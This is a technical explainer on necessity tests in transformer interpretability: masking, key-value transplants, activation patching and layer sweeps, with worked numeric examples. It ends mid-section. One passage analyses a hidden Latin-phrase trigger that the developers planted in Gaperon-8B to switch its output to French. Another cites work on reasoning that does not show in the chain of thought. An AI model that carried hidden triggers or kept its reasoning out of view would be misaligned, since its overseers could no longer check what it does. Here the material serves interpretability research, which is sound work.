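# Necessity tests in transformers: masking, key-value transplants and layer ablation in the search for what carries a model's internal state

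## What a necessity test asks of a transformer

In a necessity test, researchers disable or replace one part of a trained neural network's computation, let the rest run, and check whether some behaviour survives. In work on language models, the behaviour is usually an effect of something in the prompt. Suppose a prompt opens with "Reply in French" and, a few sentences later, asks how tall a giraffe grows. The model answers in French. Between processing the instruction and producing the answer, the network held the information that the answer should be in French somewhere among the numbers it had computed, and a necessity test is a way to find out where.

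Most of this work concerns decoder-only transformers, a variant of the 2017 transformer design that processes text from left to right and predicts what comes next. What a test can show depends on how information moves through the model.

### One token through one layer

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Pakniyat (2026), in *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models*, describes the arithmetic that follows, using the dimensions of GPT-2-small. This 2019 model is tiny by present standards but has the same basic structure as its successors. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads.

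The model looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token in a table and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum starts the token's residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, with layers affecting one another only through what they add to it. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

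Take the question mark at the end of the giraffe question as it enters a layer. The layer rescales the vector to a standard size. Each head then multiplies it by three learned matrices and gets three shorter vectors, of 64 numbers each: a query, a key and a value. Every other position has gone through the same step and has its own three. The head takes the dot product of the question mark's query with the key at each position up to and including the question mark's own, and divides by the square root of 64. A function called softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each by the total, so that they become positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Positions further to the right get a score of minus infinity and so a weight of zero, a rule known as the causal mask. In symbols, for position $i$ and each earlier position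 $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_{p \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_p / \sqrt{64})}, \qquad \text{result}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Keys and queries determine how much weight a position gets, while values determine what information it passes on. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable, so an experimenter can change either one alone.

A further matrix turns the 64-number result back into 768 numbers, and the layer adds it to the question mark's residual stream. The 12 heads run in parallel, and the layer sums their contributions. The feed-forward block then rescales the updated vector, expands it to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function, shrinks the result to 768 and adds that to the stream as well. After the twelfth layer, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by one more matrix to get a score for every token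 in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns these scores into probabilities, and the software uses them to pick the next token.

### Why earlier tokens reach later ones only through keys and values

The model first runs all the prompt's tokens through its layers in one pass, called the prefill. During this pass, it stores the keys and values of every position at every attention layer in the key-value (KV) cache. It then generates one token at a time. Each new token passes through the layers on its own, and at each attention layer the model compares the token's query with the stored keys.

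In a transformer layer, only the weighted sum inside attention carries information from one position to another, and all it takes from an earlier position is that position's key and value. Rescaling, the multiplications that make queries, keys and values, the feed-forward block and the additions to the residual stream each work on one position at a time. Because the causal mask prevents each position from drawing on anything to its right, the vectors at earlier positions do not change when more text arrives.

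Pakniyat proves from these facts that the cache is a complete state. If $X_n$ is the cache after $n$ tokens and $w$ is the next token, then $X_n$ and $w$ alone determine both the next set of vocabulary scores and the next cache, $X_{n+1}$.

Two details matter when designing a test. First, the model predicts the first output token from the vector at the last prompt position, so it can use information in the last prompt token without attending to earlier positions. Second, the model's own output feeds back in as $w$. Once the model has produced "Une girafe", those words are evidence about the language of the answer, regardless of any change to the instruction in the cache.

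The cache has a rival for the title of complete state. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, point out that every key and value is a fixed function of the residual vector at the same layer and position. The cache therefore holds derived quantities, and they call it "entirely redundant". On six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters they generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always taking the likeliest token, and got identical text. (In layers whose attention covers only a sliding window of recent text, recomputing a key also takes its position within the window. That applies to 29 of the 34 layers of Gemma 3-4B, one of the models they used.)

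The two results are compatible because "redundant" here means recomputable. Completeness is also easy to satisfy. The proposition of Qasim and colleagues holds for the residual vectors at any layer, including layer zero, where those vectors are just the embedded prompt. At layer zero, it means only that the prompt determines the output probabilities, which was already known.

Still, the two descriptions lead to interventions with different effects. Overwriting a residual vector halfway up the network can change every key and value that later layers compute at that position, whereas overwriting one stored key at first affects only the tokens whose queries are compared with it.

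The full cache holds everything later tokens can use from earlier ones, but it is still an open question which part of it matters for a given behaviour. The cache is large. Qasim and colleagues count 136 KB per token for Gemma 3-4B, or nearly 70,000 numbers.

### Models whose cache is not the whole state

The completeness result assumes that only attention layers mix positions, which is false of many recent models. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Nemotron 3 Super, which interleave attention layers with recurrent ones. A recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size state and partly overwrites it at every token. While a KV cache entry belongs to one token position, an entry in the recurrent state blends contributions from many tokens, so there is no "French" entry for a researcher to delete.

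Recurrent layers can hold a large share of a hybrid model's state. In *LatentPort*, Villani (2026) tried to transfer the memory of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to the 9-billion-parameter version. Both have 24 recurrent layers and only 8 attention layers. Villani measured the larger model's average log-loss per token (lower is better) on continuations of 64 books whose preceding text it had not processed. The loss was 3.25 with an empty state and 3.12 with the smaller model's translated attention cache. Adding the recurrent state and its accompanying buffers reduced it to 2.37, compared with 2.16 when the larger model had processed the text itself. The comparison covers one pair of models, and the keys and values went through a learned translation, so the figures don't show how a single model's memory is divided between its two stores. But they do make it unsafe to treat a hybrid model's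 KV cache as its whole state. If a researcher hides or swaps only the keys and values and the behaviour survives, the recurrent layers may have carried the information.

### Decodable, necessary, sufficient, carrier

Internal state is whatever the model has computed from earlier tokens that can affect later output. In a pure transformer, the KV cache is one full description of this state, while in a hybrid a full description also includes the recurrent state. A span is a run of consecutive prompt tokens whose influence a researcher wants to test, such as "Reply in French". A route is a path through positions and layers by which information from the span can reach the output. For example, the first token of the answer might directly use the values stored for "French" at layer 8, or a later question mark might receive information about the language at layer 4 and pass it on to the answer.

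The number of paths through a transformer grows quickly with depth. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) expand a simplified model with two layers, one head in each and no feed-forward blocks, and get four paths: around both heads, through only the first, through only the second, and through both. Twelve such layers would give 4,096 paths, without counting multiple heads or positions. Choosing which paths to list and test is therefore part of designing the experiment.

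A carrier is a part of the model's internal state that holds the information in question and through which that information affects behaviour. Calling a part a carrier is a stronger claim than three others that are often made in its place.

The weakest claim is that the information is decodable from a part. A researcher collects the question mark's residual vectors from a thousand prompts, half of which ask for French, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the halves apart. If the probe succeeds on fresh prompts, the information is there. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives the claim an exact form. The mutual information between a property $Z$ and an activation $h$ is $I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$, the drop in uncertainty about the property once someone knows the activation. A probe's expected cross-entropy error is at least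 $H(Z \mid h)$, so an accurate probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information. It doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses that information.

A part of the network is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears or weakens when a researcher removes that part and leaves the rest running. For example, if a researcher replaces the question mark's vectors with those from the same prompt without the instruction, and the model then answers in English, the original vectors were necessary, at least for that prompt and that method of removal.

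A sufficiency test puts the part into another run instead of removing it. Suppose we copy the vectors from the French run into a run with no instruction, and the giraffe answer switches to French. The vectors were then enough to produce the behaviour in that run. A part can be sufficient without being necessary, for instance if the model also keeps a usable copy of the instruction somewhere else.

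Neither necessity nor sufficiency alone shows that a part is a carrier. If a researcher deletes a late feed-forward block, the model may produce gibberish instead of French. The block was necessary for the French answer, but it was equally necessary for an English one, and it may never have held the choice of language. If a researcher gives no instruction and forces the answer to begin with "Bonjour", the rest may well follow in French. The stored keys and values of that word are then sufficient for French, though the answer in the original run may never have contained it. To call a part a carrier, a researcher has to show that it held the information in the run under study and that the behaviour depended on the information being there.

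### The counterfactual, and how it reached language models

A claim that part of a model is necessary for a behaviour is a counterfactual claim that the behaviour would have been different if that part had been different and everything computed before it had stayed the same. In most sciences, nobody can check a counterfactual directly, because a patient who took one drug, for example, can't also have taken another instead. With a language model, a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change a single number the second time.

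Harding counts a system as using the information in an activation if reducing that information, while leaving the activation otherwise unchanged, makes the system perform worse at its task. Both conditions on the intervention are hard to meet. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers decode the information, so Harding requires that the intervention make every plausible successful probe less certain. The same vector also holds information about many other properties, which the intervention may damage by accident. A necessity test can also miss a part that the model used, if a second part would have served the same function in its absence.

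Researchers studying language models took this kind of causal language largely from statistics. Probing had been the standard practice, but Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues objected in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) that a representation may contain information by coincidence, without the model using it. They credit earlier interventions by Giulianelli and colleagues, who altered the hidden states of a recurrent language model in a 2018 study, and by Elazar and colleagues, who removed linguistic information from a transformer's hidden states in 2020. To this work Vig and colleagues added causal mediation analysis, which splits a treatment's effect into the part that passes through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't. In the textbook example, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which has its own effect on their health.

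In their version the treatment is a change of wording and the intermediate variable is a neuron or an attention head. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 put the probability of "he" at 3.1% and of "she" at 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse" the ratio was about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or roughly 93. To find out what a component contributes, the experimenters mix the two runs:

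| Word in the prompt | Run that supplies the component's value | What a comparison with the plain "nurse" run gives |
|---|---|---|
| man | man | total effect |
| nurse | man | indirect effect: only the component changes |
| man | nurse | direct effect: everything except the component can change |

The indirect effect helps test sufficiency because it measures how much of the change the component can produce by itself. The direct effect helps test necessity. If most of the total effect disappears when the component is held at its "nurse" value, the change of wording depended on that component for its influence. The two effects need not add up to the total in a non-linear network, but Vig and colleagues found that they roughly did for gender bias, which they called surprising.

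Their best-known result comes from changing "she" to "he" in the prompt and intervening on the attention weights of heads in GPT-2-small. Intervening on 10 of the 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them together. This shows that the ten heads were sufficient to produce that effect, but not whether they were necessary. The full set was also easier to match because many of the other heads reduced the effect.

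Interpretability researchers now usually call the operation in the table's second row activation patching. They take an activation from one run, put it in the matching place in another, and see how this affects the output. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described the transformer in terms of its residual stream, although they analysed only toy models with one or two attention layers. Their description gave researchers a shared set of named places to intervene and a reason to expect that attention heads move information between positions. By 2024, Ferrando and colleagues treated causal interventions as a standard way to localise a behaviour.

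Research on newer architectures also tests decoding and use separately. Fu and colleagues first trained probes to recover private facts and response rules from the recurrent state of hybrid models. In a separate experiment, they copied that state between conversations that had the same public text but different assigned rules. They did this before the user's next question, so both the question and the answer came after the intervention, and they left the original attention cache in place. The model's later choice shifted, as measured by the gap between its scores for the answer that fitted the imported rule and the answer that fitted the original one. As a control, they copied a state back from the same source.

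## Choosing the prompts, the measure and the routes to test

Fu and colleagues compared conversations that had the same public text and differed only in the rule assigned to the model. Every necessity test needs a comparison like this, and the researcher has to choose it before intervening because it determines what kind of information the test can find.

### A control prompt that differs in one thing

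*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Comparing it with "The Louvre is in" picks out the parts of the model that deal with the landmark, while comparing it with an Italian version picks out the parts that track the language. A component that responds the same way to all three prompts, such as one that registers a statement about location, won't show up in either comparison.

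*Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) notes that showing a component is necessary does not identify what information it carries. The control prompt also helps with this problem, because if two prompts differ only in the language they request, any difference between the runs must at least stem from that request.

A control prompt for "Reply in French" can replace the sentence with another that has the same number of tokens, counted with the model's own tokenizer. Deleting the sentence would move every later token to an earlier position, so the runs would differ in position as well as in the instruction. "Reply in English" may have the right length, but it is also an instruction about language, so the test would compare two language instructions. "Reply in brief" leaves the language open but may shorten the answer. No replacement is perfectly neutral, so it is worth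 trying several.

An older method adds random noise to the vectors of the key tokens, so no replacement tokens are needed. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared it with swapping in similar tokens of equal length. When they traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak in the middle feed-forward layers two to five times as high as the swap did. They also tested GPT-2 small on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Certain heads normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Under noise they split it between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, so the noise had disrupted the heads as well as removing information.

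A second control can show whether the model responds to the tested information or to any change in wording. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models example sentences followed by arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", then a new sentence to label. Replacing one example with a sentence of the opposite class lowered the score by 2.87 nats. (A nat is a natural-log unit; an increase of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.) Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class and token length changed the score by only 0.08 nats. For the French instruction, "Answer in French" could serve as this control.

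### Checking that there is an effect to remove

The behaviour has to be present with the span and absent without it. This is worth checking because a prompt often supplies the same information twice.

In *Deneb-Vritra*, Khan, P and Shaik (2026) studied Laya, a 421-million-parameter encoder that chooses among options, each written as a short name and a description. Deleting every description lowered the accuracy of their fine-tuned version only from 86.4% to 83.8%, since the model could usually choose from the names alone. Masking the descriptions would therefore have had little effect. To make the two disagree, they moved each name onto another option's description. The model then followed the name on 58.8% of 951 questions and the description on 33.1%, which gave them a large effect to trace.

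It also helps if the model already answers the prompt correctly, because a wrong answer both before and after masking is hard to interpret. In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) blocked attention in language models that take audio as input, mainly on items the models already solved. Their results therefore describe how the models succeed. The same models did much worse on questions about two clips joined together, and the masking experiments do not directly show where those answers went wrong.

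The size of the measured effect also depends on how the researcher removes the information. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, altered single facts in a client's profile and counted how often a language model changed its choice of financial adviser. For the fact that the model ranked as most influential, substituting the most different valid value changed the choice 61.5% of the time, and blanking the fact out changed it 53.1% of the time. For the fact it ranked third, the figures were 32.2% and 25.4%. The top-ranked fact had the larger effect under both methods, but blanking produced smaller effects than substitution.

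### A graded score and the normalised effect

Here is an invented example. After "Reply in French", the prompt asks how tall a giraffe grows, once in English and once in French, so that without the instruction the model is equally likely to answer in either language. The researcher scores the start of the answer by its log-odds:

$$m = \log \frac{P(\text{French opening})}{P(\text{English opening})}$$

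If each language has only one likely opening token, $m$ is the difference between the two tokens' logits, the raw scores that go into the final softmax, because the softmax's shared denominator cancels.

Suppose $m$ is 4.0 with the instruction and 0.0 with the control prompt. The instruction has raised the odds of French from even to about 55 to 1. The researcher now masks the instruction from some positions at some layers, and $m$ falls to 3.8, or about 45 to 1. The normalised effect is the change the intervention causes, divided by the change caused by taking the information out of the prompt:

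$$N = \frac{m_{\text{with}} - m_{\text{intervened}}}{m_{\text{with}} - m_{\text{without}}} = \frac{4.0 - 3.8}{4.0 - 0.0} = 0.05$$

This mask removed 5% of the instruction's effect. $N$ is 0 if the mask removes none of the effect and 1 if the mask brings the score down to the control's. $N$ is negative if the mask strengthens the behaviour and exceeds 1 if the mask pushes the score past the control's. Zhang and Nanda divide by the same gap, but they put activations from the intact run into the control run and measure how much of the effect returns.

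The mask lowered the probability of French from 98.2% to 97.8%. A model that always takes the likelier opening would still answer in French, so a count of changed answers would have missed the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a yes-or-no score can make a real contributor look unimportant because it doesn't cross the threshold alone, or make one contributor look decisive because it happened to push the total over the threshold. Most contributions are small. In Gao and Gao's experiments, no attention head directly added more than 0.2 nats to the answer's score, so a score of 1.3 nats needed at least seven heads.

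Probability is graded too, but it distorts the sizes of effects. The 0.2 drop in logit difference that lowered probability by 0.4 percentage points at the top of the scale would lower it by about 5 points near even odds. Probability also can't fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names in their John-and-Mary sentences, the originally correct name had an average probability of 0.03. A head that suppresses the correct name could lower this average by 0.03 at most, and measuring probability missed one such head that the logit difference detected.

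The results should still include the count of changed answers, because a user would notice those. Khan and colleagues report both how often the model picks the option with the misleading name and the gap between that option's score and the correct option's score.

In the invented example, the control score is 0.0, but a thoroughly broken model would also score roughly 0.0 if it gave both openings the same tiny probability. A mask that broke the model could therefore score $N = 1$. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this as a false positive that logit differences are prone to, and recommend also looking at the individual answers' scores. Another safeguard is to measure something the mask should not affect. On a sample of 320 questions, Khan and colleagues blocked attention to the option names in four layers, which cut the rate of following a misleading name from 66.9% to 16.2%. With the names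 in their proper places, accuracy was 90.0% under the same mask, compared with 90.3% before.

Normalised effects also need not add up to 1. In Llama-3.2-3B, changing the class of one example sentence moved Gao and Gao's score by only 0.23 nats. They then copied the stored keys and values at the label tokens from the changed prompt into the original run, one band of layers at a time. Layers 7–13 and layers 14–20 each shifted the score by 0.15 nats, which gives an $N$ of about 0.65. With the small shifts from the other two bands, the total is nearly 1.6. If a route runs through both middle bands, an intervention on either can break it, so its effect is counted in both. The denominator is small here too, so an error of 0.05 nats would change $N$ by more than 0.2.

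### Routes as cuts in a graph

We can draw the model's computation as a graph with a point for each token position at each layer. The residual stream adds an edge from each point to the same position in the next layer, and attention adds edges from earlier positions to later ones. Masking deletes some of the attention edges. In graph theory, a cut is a set of deletions that leaves no path from one point to another. A mask is a full cut if it closes every path from the span to the answer, and a partial cut if it closes only some of them.

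The answer position, where the model predicts the first word of its answer, can read the span directly or through a token in between, such as the full stop after the instruction. Zhang and colleagues tested both routes by separately blocking three groups of edges: from audio to answer, from audio to the text of the prompt, and from that text to the answer. Speech transcription generally got worse by the most when the answer could not attend to the audio. Blocking the edges that pass through the text did more harm to answering questions about a recording.

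The model's internal state can also affect later output through words the model has already generated, such as "Une girafe". In an experiment in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), researchers steered models' activations towards positive or negative valence while the models wrote descriptions. The resulting words alone shifted a later choice, but leaving the original cache in place generally shifted it more, so the cache held something that the words did not. To exclude the effect of generated words, a researcher can score only the first token of the answer, or feed the same answer tokens into every run and compare the probabilities the model gives them.

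A model with two attention layers has few enough paths that we can list them all. Let S be the instruction, M the full stop after it and A the answer position. A can read S directly at layer 1 or layer 2, or M can read S at layer 1 and A can read M at layer 2. Anything M reads at layer 2 can't reach A, because there is no later attention layer in which A could read M.

| Mask | A reads S at layer 1 | A reads S at layer 2 | A reads S through M |
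|---|---|---|---|
| A cannot attend to S at layer 1 | closed | open | open |
| A cannot attend to S at either layer | closed | closed | open |
| M cannot attend to S at either layer | open | open | closed |
| Neither A nor M can attend to S at either layer | closed | closed | closed |

### Why a full cut has to work

The mask in the last row must remove the instruction's influence, whatever the model has learned. Before the first layer, each position's vector depends only on its own token and position, so no vector outside the span depends on the instruction. If this is true at one layer, it is also true at the next, because attention reads only from positions that the mask leaves visible, none of which are in the span, and every other operation works on one position at a time. It is therefore true at every layer up to the output.

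The proof applies only if the mask covers every later position, including generated tokens, at every layer, and is in place from the start of prefill. If the researcher switches it on after prefill, the full stop may already hold a copy of the instruction. The proof also assumes that only attention moves information between positions, so it fails for hybrid models with recurrent layers.

Gao and Gao make the same argument about transplants. They exchanged the labels "foo" and "bar" throughout a prompt, then copied the keys and values at the label tokens, from every layer, into the original run. In Qwen3-4B this reproduced the whole change of −7.18 nats, which, they write, "only checks the harness". In SmolLM3-3B, copying only layers 21–29 reproduced −2.94 of the −5.55 nats. No theorem determines that result in advance, so it is evidence about the model.

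Fully masking the span is still worth doing as a check on the code. "Reply in French" and "Reply in brief" must then give the same score, up to rounding error, because nothing outside the span can depend on which of them the prompt contains. If the scores differ, either the mask lets some information through or the researcher overlooked a path in the architecture.

The shared score may differ slightly from that of the visible control prompt, because masked tokens still take up positions. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) confirmed on a Llama model that masking tokens is equivalent to deleting them without renumbering the tokens that follow, which leaves a gap in the positions. Such gaps can lower accuracy. In a retrieval task with 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, masking the filler reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 percentage points, while leaving it visible caused no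 loss. A three-word instruction leaves a far smaller gap, but its place in the prompt can also cause trouble. Many attention heads put their spare weight on the first token, known as an attention sink, so Liu kept the opening tokens visible. If "Reply in French" opens the prompt, masking it also hides the sink. The simplest remedy is to put a neutral sentence before the instruction.

### What partial cuts can show

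When a mask leaves some paths open, nothing in the architecture settles whether the behaviour will survive. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained three small ten-layer transformers to convert a number into another base and report one of its digits. The prompt gave the number, the base and the position of the wanted digit. They then stopped the output positions from attending to the token that specified the digit's position, at different sets of layers:

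| Layers masked | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Layer 0 only | 99.83% (unchanged) |
| Layers 0–1 | 73.08% |
| Layers 2–9 | 91.04% |
| All ten layers | 32.06% |

Masking the bottom two layers lowered accuracy by about 27 points and masking the top eight lowered it by about 9, but masking all ten lowered it by 68, nearly twice the sum. Each group of layers seems able to partly make up for the loss of the other. Some of the excess may come from the measure, though, because weakening an answer doesn't affect accuracy until the answer changes.

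If the full cut removes a behaviour but every partial cut leaves it intact, the information must travel by more than one route, as long as the partial cuts together cover every attention edge. A single route would use particular edges, and a partial cut that included any of them would have broken it. In the two-layer model, if the behaviour survives when A cannot attend to S, the path through M is enough. If it also survives when M cannot attend to S, direct reading is also enough.

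In this argument, the behaviour counts as intact only if its scores stay near full strength, even when no answers change. The invented mask with $N = 0.05$ changed no answers but removed part of the effect, and twenty masks like it could account for the whole effect if their contributions added up.

Blocking a second route in a transformer can also restore some of the performance lost by blocking the first. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) masked attention in π0.5, a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. Without masking, the model succeeded in 93.5% of episodes on a suite of ten simulated tasks. When they blocked attention between the images and the instruction during prefill, success fell to zero. When they also hid the instruction from the action tokens during generation, success rose to 71.5%. Perhaps the instruction, processed without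 the images, disrupted the actions until the second mask hid it. A behaviour can fail after a partial cut because a path left open now carries a damaged signal.

### What "exhaustive" can mean

A researcher who claims to have searched every route may have masked each layer singly, each position singly, or every combination of layers and positions. These searches can give different results, as in the two-layer model when each of its three paths can produce the behaviour alone. Masking S from both A and M at layer 1 still lets A read S at layer 2, and masking S from both at layer 2 leaves the two paths that begin at layer 1. Masking S from A at both layers leaves the path through M, and masking S from M at both layers leaves the direct reads. These four masks complete the sweeps over single layers and single positions, but none removes the behaviour, even though the instruction reaches the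 answer only through the three listed paths. To remove the behaviour, a mask has to hide S from A at both layers and from M at layer 1.

Testing every combination is impractical because each added layer or position doubles the number of masks, so most researchers mask several neighbouring layers together. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) did so because a single-layer mask would have left information free to move between positions at another layer. Zhang and colleagues moved a window of five layers up through the network. According to *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025), a window that is too small may show little effect because the information moves over several consecutive layers, while one that is too large gives little indication of where it moves. An effect found with a window should be attributed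 to the window as a whole. In Khan and colleagues' encoder, the four-layer mask lowered the rate of following a misleading name by about 50 points, but no single head accounted for more than 9.

Another option is to mask progressively more layers. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) reports masking retrieved text from selected tokens in Gemma-3-27B at layers 0 to $k$, for increasing values of $k$. The results of such a sweep depend on where it starts, because each new layer is added to a mask that already blocks some paths. Darade and Thorat therefore ran theirs from both ends. When they started from the bottom, accuracy kept falling as they extended the mask past layer 1, which suggests that the later layers matter. But accuracy was still 99.75% with layers 4–9 all masked when they started from the top.

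## Masking a span of the prompt

A mask controls which positions can read which others. To hide "Reply in French" from the answer position, a researcher steps in after each head has computed its scores and before the softmax turns them into weights. Wherever the answer position would read a token of the instruction, the researcher adds minus infinity to the score. If $s_{ij}$ is the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and $M_{ij}$ is $-\infty$ for blocked pairs and 0 for all others, the weights become

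$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij} + M_{ij})}{\sum_{p \le i} \exp(s_{ip} + M_{ip})}$$

A blocked pair gets a weight of zero, as later positions do under the causal mask. Darade and Thorat set the blocked scores to minus one billion, which also gives a weight of zero because the computer rounds the exponential to zero.

The weights still have to sum to one, so masking a span raises the weights of the other positions. If the span had a share $A$ of the head's attention, masking it divides every other weight by $1 - A$. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Masking the first position raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27, about three times what they were. A mask therefore removes the span's contribution and also amplifies the head's other inputs. The other weights grow by about 5% if the span had 5% of the attention, but tenfold if it had 90%.

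Attention shares that large are common at the first token, the attention sink. *Thinking Outside the Box* (DeLise and Cromelin, 2026) cites StreamingLLM, a 2023 method for processing long texts with a small cache. StreamingLLM permanently keeps the cache entries of the first few tokens because predictions get much worse without them. If a mask covers the first token and the behaviour disappears, the cause may be this disruption rather than the loss of the instruction.

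Some researchers overwrite the span's stored keys and values with zeros, which differs slightly from masking. A key of zeros has a dot product of zero with every query, and the exponential of zero is one, so the position still receives some attention weight but adds nothing to the output. In the example above, zeroing the first position gives weights of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The head's output shrinks, whereas a mask would shift the first position's weight to the other positions.

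### Which layers to mask

Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced this kind of masking, which they called attention knockout, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) to study how models retrieve facts. They blocked attention in a window of neighbouring layers at a time so that the information could not move at the next layer instead. When Shi and colleagues hid the camera images from the action tokens of the robot-control model π0.5, even a narrow mask around the most vulnerable layer cut its success rate from 93.5% to 4%.

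*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports cumulative sweeps from both ends on a behaviour much like the French instruction. The sweeps used Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers planted a three-word Latin phrase in its training data. When an English text ends with this phrase, the model continues in French. Kulumba and colleagues measured the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones. The median difference was 5.5 with the phrase and −0.7 without it. They then zeroed the cache entries of the phrase's nine tokens at different sets of layers.

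When they did this one layer at a time, layers 0 and 17 mattered most. In the sweep from the bottom, the preference for French was gone from the start and did not return as they added layers. In the sweep from the top, zeroing only late layers had no effect, but the preference gradually weakened as they extended the zeroing down towards layer 17.

The upward sweep gives almost no information about layers 1 to 31, because masking layer 0 alone removed the whole effect. The downward sweep suggests that the model had finished reading the phrase well before the last layers, and a separate test supports this. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting the residual stream at any of the first eight tokens had little effect, while corrupting it at the ninth removed the switch to French. By then, the information had collected at the ninth token, the position from which the model predicts the next word.

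The result for layer 0 is harder to interpret because zeroing a cache entry affects every position that reads it, including the other tokens of the phrase. Each Latin word consists of three tokens, and the model seems to assemble the words before it combines them. Without the layer 0 entries, it may simply have failed to assemble the words. The evidence for layer 17 is also mixed, because removing that layer's entire attention output did not reduce the effect enough to confirm its role.

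Darade and Thorat blocked attention only from the output positions, and masking layer 0 alone changed nothing in their small arithmetic networks. The token that specified which digit to report came last in the prompt, so no position between it and the output could relay its information. Blocking the output positions at all ten layers therefore removed all access to that token. The remaining 32% accuracy is what the networks could score from the number and the base alone.

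Adding layer 1 to the mask on layers 2–9 lowered accuracy by 56 percentage points, from 91.04% to 35.06%, close to that floor. The output positions could not then read the token at any later layer. In the upward sweep, adding layer 1 to a mask on layer 0 lowered accuracy by only 27 points, because the output positions could still read the token at later layers. Layer 1's measured effect was twice as large in one sweep as in the other, so a figure for a single layer is hard to interpret without a list of the other layers masked at the time. With layers 2–9 masked, two of the three networks scored about 95% and the third scored 82.5%.

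These masks do not show what information the output positions get from the token. Besides the digit position, the token's vectors held the number divided by the relevant power of the base, an intermediate step in the textbook solution, which a linear probe could recover with an $R^2$ of 0.96. To test whether the output used this quotient, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values that the output positions received from the token with those from a different prompt, at every layer. When the two prompts differed only in the number, or only in the base, all the answers stayed the same. When they differed only in the digit position, 99.84% of the answers changed to the other prompt's answer. The output positions were getting the digit position from the token, and the quotient, though easy to decode, did not affect the answer through the token's keys and values.

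They repeated the exchange of digit positions at layer 1 alone. On average, 67.63% of the answers switched, ranging from 43% to 81% across the three networks. This fits the masking results. Layer 1 has a large influence on the answer, but the later layers can partly correct it.

### Blocking positions in the middle of the prompt

A mask can also be applied to positions other than the ones that produce the answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that some models answer arithmetic questions more accurately when a fixed filler string such as "1 2 3 4 5 6", about 100 tokens long, stands between the question and the answer. One possible explanation is that the model uses the extra positions to work on the problem. To do that, the filler positions would have to attend to the problem, so the paper used a mask to prevent it.

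Baherwani and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-235B on 1,000 multiplications of four-digit numbers. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model got 57.3% right without filler and 60.9% with it. When they masked the filler's attention to everything before it, accuracy was 60.7%, so nearly all of the gain remained. In another run of this test, the same mask raised accuracy from 47.2% to 48.8%. With ten worked examples and random numbers as filler, it raised accuracy from 66.4% to 68.4%.

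Accuracy changes of one or two points are within the noise in this second set of experiments. Baherwani and colleagues ran the unmasked test without examples four times, and accuracy ranged from 47.2% to 50.8%. The largest drop from any mask was 2.7 points, when they stopped the filler tokens from attending to one another. In one of the tests with ten worked examples, the model scored 70.3% without filler and 69.8% with the digits of pi as filler, so there was no accuracy gain for a mask to remove. The filler did raise the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.329, and it stayed at that level when they hid the worked examples from the filler.

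With all of these masks, the answer position could still attend directly to both the question and the filler, so the masks tested only the route from the earlier text through the filler.

### When later tokens already hold the information

When the mask begins matters a great deal. Processing the prompt normally and masking only during the answer is convenient, but later prompt tokens may already have copied the instruction, and they stay visible.

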